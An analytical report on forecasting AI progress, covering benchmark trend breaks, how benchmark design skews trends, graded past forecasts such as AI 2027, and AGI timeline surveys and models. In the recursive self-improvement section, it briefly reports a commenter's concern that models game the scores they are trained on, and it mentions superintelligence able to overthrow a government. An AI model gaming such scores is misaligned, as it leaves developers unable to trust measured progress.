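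Fitting a new trend only to scores from after the change would have worked very well. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, a rise of 14.8 points a year. Extending this trend to June 2026 gives 162.4, almost exactly the actual score. This accuracy is partly luck, since starting from o1 in December 2024 gives 159.6. The same strategy failed badly in DNA sequencing. Forecasters in both fields would have had a short record and a plausible story about a new technology, and it is hard to see how they could have known in advance where the strategy would work.

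### A break, or one longer trend?

The best evidence for a break is a set of hindcasts by Epoch AI, which fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, forecast the later results and repeated this as each new result was added. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. The tests covered its own index, METR's task lengths, the mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. On all of these except WeirdML, two straight lines were most accurate, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

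There is also a good case that one longer trend continued. In Epoch AI's tests, several smoothly accelerating curves forecast nearly as well as a trend with a single break, and Epoch AI has acknowledged that real accelerations may be more gradual. Within a few months, companies also increased their use of reinforcement learning, used more computation on each answer and had models write out their reasoning, so the data cannot show how much each change contributed.

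The period before the change may have been the unusual one. The frontier rose by only about four points in the fifteen months after GPT-4, compared with about seven in the year before it. The acceleration is about twofold when measured against the trend from the end of 2021, but looks nearly fivefold against the trend from GPT-4 to mid-2024. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so it is unclear from the longer record how unusual the lull was. METR's record begins in 2019, and until March 2025 a single exponential fitted it well, better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

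If the trend broke once, the frontier should keep rising by about 14 points a year, but if it has been accelerating smoothly, the rate should keep growing. The scores up to June 2026 fit a single break better, because a straight line through the first year of reasoning models closely predicted the next ten months. Epoch AI's line puts the frontier at about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. Smooth acceleration looks more plausible on METR's measure, where doubling times have continued to shorten.

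On either reading, a forecaster who extended the 2023–24 rate would have been far too pessimistic, as most people who forecast AI progress were. This happened even though no rival paradigm took over. The number of competing approaches was a poor guide to the risk of a structural break in this case, because the leading approach could still be improved by a new and very effective training method.

### How benchmarks distort slopes

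Some of the apparent change in pace may come from the tests. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year on the scale in Epoch AI's formula, and a benchmark's questions all have a = 1 and the same difficulty. If the model starts at 50%, it scores 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next four years. Its ability grows at a constant rate, but its score rises less each year, an effect called saturation.

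Item response theory corrects for the curve but cannot restore lost precision. With 100 such questions, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.20 units at a score of 50% and 0.75 at 98%. One mislabelled question also matters much more near the top. The data are therefore least reliable for the newest models, which most affect the latest slope.

In 2026, METR warned that measured task lengths above 16 hours were unreliable with its old set of tasks. Small analytical choices then mattered more. METR (2026) calculated that capping task lengths at 8 hours would cut its 50% estimates by 10–15%. Leaving out models with unreliable measurements also causes bias. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule and omits every model above 16 hours from its projections. This tends to flatten the trend, because a model near the limit stays in the data if its measured length happens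 to be too low and drops out if it is too high.

The choice of tasks can instead make the trend steeper. Suppose an index averages coding, which improves by 20 points a year, and writing, which improves by 5. With equal weights, the index rises by 12.5 points a year. If its designers add coding tests until they make up 80% of the index, it rises by 17, although neither skill is improving faster. One objection in *General capability*, a 2026 forum post, is that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so an apparent acceleration may partly reflect which tests people chose to write. METR says that it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years.

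Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best when a computer can check the answer, so since 2024 companies have trained models hardest on the kinds of task that the indices measure. WeirdML, the one measure that shows no acceleration, allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that training has not focused on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

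METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

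Results like these show a gap in level, which need not affect the trend. METR found that task lengths for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but also grew exponentially. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trends differ as well. He compares task lengths extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one from June to October 2026.

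If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace, and a forecaster could adjust for the lag by shifting the dates. If the ratio keeps growing, no fixed shift will work, and benchmark trends will become steadily less useful for forecasting what AI does at work. Four months of figures from one company are not enough to tell which is happening.

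## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Extending the AI trend of 2023–24 would have given forecasts for 2026 that were far too low. Forecasters may also know which methods AI companies are trying, and they can guess when the pace will change. Since 2021, several groups have collected dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress, and enough of these have come due to check whether the extra knowledge helped. Errors are measured as forecast minus result, so a negative error means that AI progressed faster than the forecaster expected.

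### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind of the best AI scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two benchmarks that attracted the most attention were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. For June 2022, the MATH forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, while the MMLU forecast was 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

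Most of the forecast error on MATH came from a single system, Minerva. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, reports that Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50% almost exactly at the deadline. Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote among its answers. One reader recalled, in a comment on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, that the forecasters had results only from older models, which used neither written reasoning nor majority voting. If Minerva had appeared a few weeks later, the same forecast would have been about 6 points too high, so one benchmark in one year is weak evidence of bias.

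In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023 that proved much better. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then set the record mainly because it was larger and had more training data, so a new method can't explain this miss as it can the first year's miss on MATH.

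In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

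| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The errors all have the same sign, but better language models raise scores on all four tests, so the errors are not independent evidence. A well-calibrated group could give one underlying development a 10% chance and still see it happen. The experts gave an average of about 25%, which is hardly a miss.

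The superforecasters' first-round answers are better evidence against them. Steinhardt notes that their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. They had not taken Minerva into account, perhaps because they ran out of time.

The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated two other young technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Earlier experts in the same field had been too pessimistic about solar and wind.

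An older set of questions shows a similar split within AI. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts on 69 questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had commissioned in 2019. The forecasts were not biased overall, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Their forecasts were no less accurate at longer horizons.

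Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts for 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

### The 2025 survey beside a trend forecast

Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

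Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made statistical forecasts for three of the same benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025. The forecasts were for January 2026. They fitted a straight line to the frontier's ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, and then an S-curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. In hindcasts on 38 models, the method's typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

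| Benchmark | Score at the time | Survey median | Trend forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | none | 40.7% |

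The two kinds of forecast made nearly the same errors on SWE-bench Verified (7 points too high for the survey, 6 for the trend) and Cybench (20 and 16 points too low). On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right and the trend was too low by 0.40. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the extra computation that reasoning models use, and for RE-Bench they had only results from models in simple set-ups. The survey's respondents could allow for reasoning models, which seems to have helped on RE-Bench. But that is only one benchmark, and the survey did no better than the trend on Cybench, which tests similar skills.

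The survey's FrontierMath forecast looks like its best, but it combines two opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and the reported record jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the record had already passed the median pre-announcement forecast by the end of 2024. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 points below the eventual result and the post-announcement median about 10 points above it. Forecasters did not anticipate the new method, and once they had seen it, they expected slightly too much from it.

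The respondents' uncertainty was about right on benchmarks. They could give 80% ranges, and on average across the five benchmarks, about 80% of these contained the result. For the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges did. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would not have closed the gap. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold.

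### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts by various groups. The table combines his results, from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), with results from two Forecasting Research Institute reports on the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

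| Forecaster and question | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Median expert, hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Median expert, task length at 80% success | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

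Every forecast in the table underestimated progress or is about to. The median expert had not expected 33% on the hard programming problems until the end of 2030. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's, but scores had almost reached its 2030 figure of 97% more than three years early.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted in six months tended to take six to eighteen. The leaders' ranking is the least certain because they chose the subjects of their public remarks and did not answer the panel's questions. The gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on the question. In spring 2026, for example, superforecasters expected a task length of 3.5 hours, slightly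 more than the experts did. Forecasters in general were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly in the belief that AI would produce new insights much later than it would solve hard problems with known solutions.

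Forecasters were also slow to expect AI to match them at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10–15 years and economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up on that one benchmark, a result closer to Cowen's estimate than to Silver's.

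Forecasts of practical tasks have held up better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her mid-August scoring. AI had done, or probably done, three of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, research good enough for a top mathematics journal. Organising a wedding was still far off. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. But if her probabilities were well calibrated, AI would be expected to do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, so these ten forecasts look only slightly cautious, if at all.

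AI Digest repeated its survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The results will be known after the end of December.

### AI 2027, a forecast that was too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, progress predicted to take 13 months would take 20. They revised the figure to about 75% in July.

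The scenario overestimated some measures of progress and underestimated others. It forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. The company's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario forecast revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company, while Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion.

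The overall percentage depends on how the predictions are graded. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, or a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse measure. METR's task lengths were on pace with their model but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then put the overall pace at 70–90%, but it also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, which may explain some of the apparent improvement.

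The scenario described what its authors thought was the most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so it was harder to match than a median forecast. Even so, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace over 18 months means it was four or five months too early, whereas several cautious forecasts were years too late.

### Extrapolation against judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. It probably beat the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules, so the result may not apply to AI benchmarks.

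When the panel answered in spring 2026, the longest task length METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every 216 days, almost exactly the pace METR had measured from 2019 to early 2025. At the faster pace of 2025, a doubling every 135 days, the length would have reached about 5.5 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

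Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026 when forecasting the length of tasks that AI could complete with 50% success by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. By March, 24 hours already seemed much too low. Extending the faster 2025 pace from Claude Opus 4.5, which was at about 4.8 hours, gives roughly 37 hours. In November, METR estimated about a work week for the best models, but it used newer tasks, so the comparison is loose.

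In both cases, judgement either moved the forecast in the right direction or did not change it, and extending the recent trend would have been more accurate. But choosing which years to extend also takes judgement. In 2012, a short trend in DNA sequencing looked just as convincing, and extending it led to a forecast about 70 times too low.

### Why the forecasts missed

New methods account for some of the largest errors. Minerva's techniques surprised the MATH forecasters in 2022, and o3 surprised the early FrontierMath forecasters. The panel's errors need another explanation, because it began forecasting almost a year after the first reasoning models appeared. Todd says nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and the forecasts would have been more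 accurate if progress had slowed.

Todd had not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the log-odds scale that Epoch AI's formula uses, the two steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will therefore underestimate progress on a benchmark with low scores. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, and repeating that gain in log-odds gives a forecast of 96% for the end of 2026. Starting instead from the 18.7% that Epoch AI measured for o3 gives 67%. Both forecasts are far above 32%, but the choice of starting score changes the result by 29 percentage points.

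Forecasts of benchmark scores can switch from too low to too high near the top of the scale. Some forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly through the middle of the scale to about 90%, but scores stopped at 81%.

Poor question design added errors in both directions:

- Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be. One forecaster thought that this might explain a miss on MMLU but very probably not the one on MATH.
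- The MATH record for 2023 was 69.6% under a rule against calculators. A system that could run code reached 84.3% soon afterwards.
- The hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems numbered only 15, according to a reader's comment on the Institute's report, so one more solved problem raises a score by nearly 7 points. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems.
- OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025, which left one survey question without an answer.

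Prieto found no common cause behind the biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament. None of these misses resulted from a paper that happened to appear just before the deadline, as Minerva had.

None of the forecasting exercises recorded how many approaches were competing, and language models led throughout, so the results cannot show whether competition between approaches makes AI progress harder to predict. The forecasts had large errors even though one approach stayed in the lead, as also happened with wind power.

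So far, accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to help decide how much weight to give longer-term forecasts. That would require short-term accuracy to predict long-term accuracy, which the 2022 tournament cannot test until its first long-range questions come due in 2030.

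## What diversity of approaches implies for AI timelines

Long-range forecasts of transformative AI cannot be checked yet, so anyone estimating when it will arrive has to judge whether present methods can produce it. These methods are large language models, further training by reinforcement learning, and more computing power for both. If they are enough, the date depends on how fast progress with them continues. Otherwise it also depends on when somebody finds another paradigm, so the number of directions researchers are exploring matters.

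### Are present methods enough?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and co-founder of OpenAI, expects progress to depend on new ideas again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he sees an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply less of what they learn to new situations. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. LeCun's and Silver's companies are also betting on new ideas, since neither plans to rely mainly on human text. Andrej Karpathy, another early OpenAI researcher, told Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work) was a decade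 away, though he thought the remaining problems were solvable.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that AI companies' purchases suggested they were not close to building a system that learns as people do. The companies were buying from a supply chain that had grown up to build practice environments, which teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People do not need a separate course for every program they use at work, and a system that learned as they do would not either, so companies close to building one would have little reason to pay for such training. This is good evidence about what the models of 2025 lacked, but weaker evidence about how far away the solution was, because a company may reasonably buy a stopgap while it works on something better.

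Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, takes the other side. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), he writes that deep learning has spent ten years overcoming one supposed limit after another. He takes two limits seriously, continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training) and data efficiency (models need far more examples than people do), but doubts that AI has to overcome either before it can speed up AI research. A company could collect the experience of all its deployed agents and retrain the model often, which might make up for each agent's slow learning. He expects further paradigms to follow soon after research accelerates.

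On this argument, present methods need only be good enough to help find their successors. Patel now largely agrees. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and cites three developments:

- AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
- METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI.
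- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Todd adds that all four things he expected to drive progress through 2028 have kept working so far. These are training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and the software that lets models act as agents.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that AI has begun to automate proofs but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields, abilities that the search for a new paradigm would seem to need. Patel replies that AI companies care whether a training recipe works and hardly at all about theory, so persistent trial and error goes further in AI research than in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks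 people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. That may be right, but the argument relies on hindsight, which Henderson warned about in the case of lithography's optical limits. A search in 2015 would also have had to try the many combinations that led nowhere.

Cindy Wu, a commenter on Patel's essay, raises a different problem. Trial and error needs a score to improve, and she thinks most of the work lies in defining scores that models cannot game. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that some good scores do not depend on any paradigm. One could measure how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Such measures would also help forecasters compare language models with a rival that works quite differently.

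Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has another reason for doubt. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Erdil says the main disagreement is about whether better AI could keep accelerating AI research with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. A very fast takeoff would require this feedback to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is insufficient and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

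The past year's evidence has favoured the optimists about present methods, but nearly all of it comes from work whose results a computer can check. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still cannot do his video editor's job. He thinks faster progress in AI research will close such gaps. If it does not, the critics of 2025 may have been right that a new paradigm is needed, though wrong about which achievements would come first.

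### Current dates and what they refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 using a strict definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

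It is easy to misread the 2050 figure because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. Including it, the experts give roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.)

The usual source for AI researchers' views is still an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Their median date for unaided machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. They answered a year before the first reasoning models, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people who choose to work in AI may be more optimistic about the field than others.

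People who build AI or write about it full time give much earlier dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would include exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects human-level ability across a broad range of cognition within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

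The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI can automate all white-collar work.

| Source of the forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
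|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
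| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |

Some of these forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Lifland and colleagues say so explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, attaches a similar condition to his one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year. A slowdown is a real possibility, since more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier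 development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. If one happens, a forecast that assumed otherwise can look too early in hindsight even though the technical judgement behind it was sound.

### How wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues also asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. It is hard to see which occupation such machines could not do, so the respondents were presumably picturing different things, perhaps whole jobs in the first question and isolated skills in the second. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the question gave a year and asked for a probability, or gave a probability and asked for a year.

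A definition that covers every occupation gives a later date because the milestone is reached only when AI passes the threshold in the slowest one. This is the best-of-n argument in reverse. Suppose there are 500 non-physical occupations, and the years in which AI passes the threshold in them vary around 2030 with a standard deviation of four years (invented figures). If the occupations are independent, the last should pass about three standard deviations late, in 2042. Real occupations would have a lot in common, which shortens the delay, but two people who agree completely about typical jobs could still give dates many years apart.

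The panel's question adds a further complication because it is about what other panelists will say. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, and expects the other panelists to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticises a related question from the same year, about the state of AI in 2030. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

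The average value a panelist expects and the value they think most likely can be very different. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that everyone will recognise it if it happens. The share of the panel choosing "rapid" will then be either about 100% or about zero. The average of those possibilities is 23%, but the most likely value is zero, so a panelist with this belief could answer either 23% or zero. The institute has since corrected its report to match the question.

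The wording of a question can greatly change forecasts of very unlikely events. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the same critic cites a 2023 survey in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when answering in percentages. When people answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other rare events for comparison, the median was 750,000 times lower, about 1 in 15 million. Forecasts of AGI dates involve less extreme probabilities, so wording should distort them less.

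Forecasts also depend on whether the question is about AI's impact or its capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average, the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Their forecast for transformative AI by 2040 is therefore 35% if the term means level 9 or above, and 70% if it means level 8 or above. The same experts' answers on AGI imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039.

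### How timeline models treat new paradigms

Timeline models are more explicit about their assumptions than surveys, but most don't account for a change of paradigm. The oldest family of models estimates how much computing power AGI would need, using the human brain as a guide. According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated the computation needed to train a brain-like system and gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the industrial revolution.

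Cotra counted better software as extra computing power by using effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If, for illustration, computing power grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year, and a requirement of a million times today's level would be met in 5.6 years. A new method that needed a thousandth of the computation would bring that date forward by 2.8 years.

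In a model based on effective compute, a new paradigm can save time but is never necessary, because present methods always reach the goal with enough computing power. If critics of present methods are right, no amount of computing power would let these methods match the new paradigm, and the model cannot represent that case.

Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement and added feedback, so that progress speeds up as AI automates more of the many tasks in AI research and development. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and software have since grown faster than he expected, and the newer data move the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model allows for AI that finds better algorithms, and so perhaps for AI that finds new paradigms, but it treats these discoveries only as faster steady improvement.

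The AI Futures Project's model has stages. It first predicts when AI will automate coding, then when it will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally how fast AI improves once people are no longer needed in the research. The December 2025 version found the first date by extending METR's trend in task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simplest version of the uplift method,

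uplift(t) − 1 = (uplift now − 1) · 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when coding is fully automated. The quantity on the left has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts automated coding in about May 2028.

Kokotajlo gained confidence when all three forecasting methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement gives some protection against a flaw in one measure, such as the unreliable timings of METR's longest tasks, but little against a limit to current AI methods, which would slow growth in task length, revenue and uplift together.

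In December 2025 Kokotajlo asked whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes. In the theory of trend forecasts, that chance corresponds to λ, the rate at which changes arrive, and s is their typical size. The model instead used a curve that steepens smoothly. His parameters gave automated coding in 2029 with that curve and in 2034 with a plain exponential. A plain exponential at the faster pace since 2024 gave 2030.

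The same post offers a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's record begins in 2019, so by this rule the trend should last until about 2033. But if the change of pace in 2024 started a new trend, the rule gives 2028 or 2029. The estimate of when the next break will come therefore depends on what the forecaster counts as a break.

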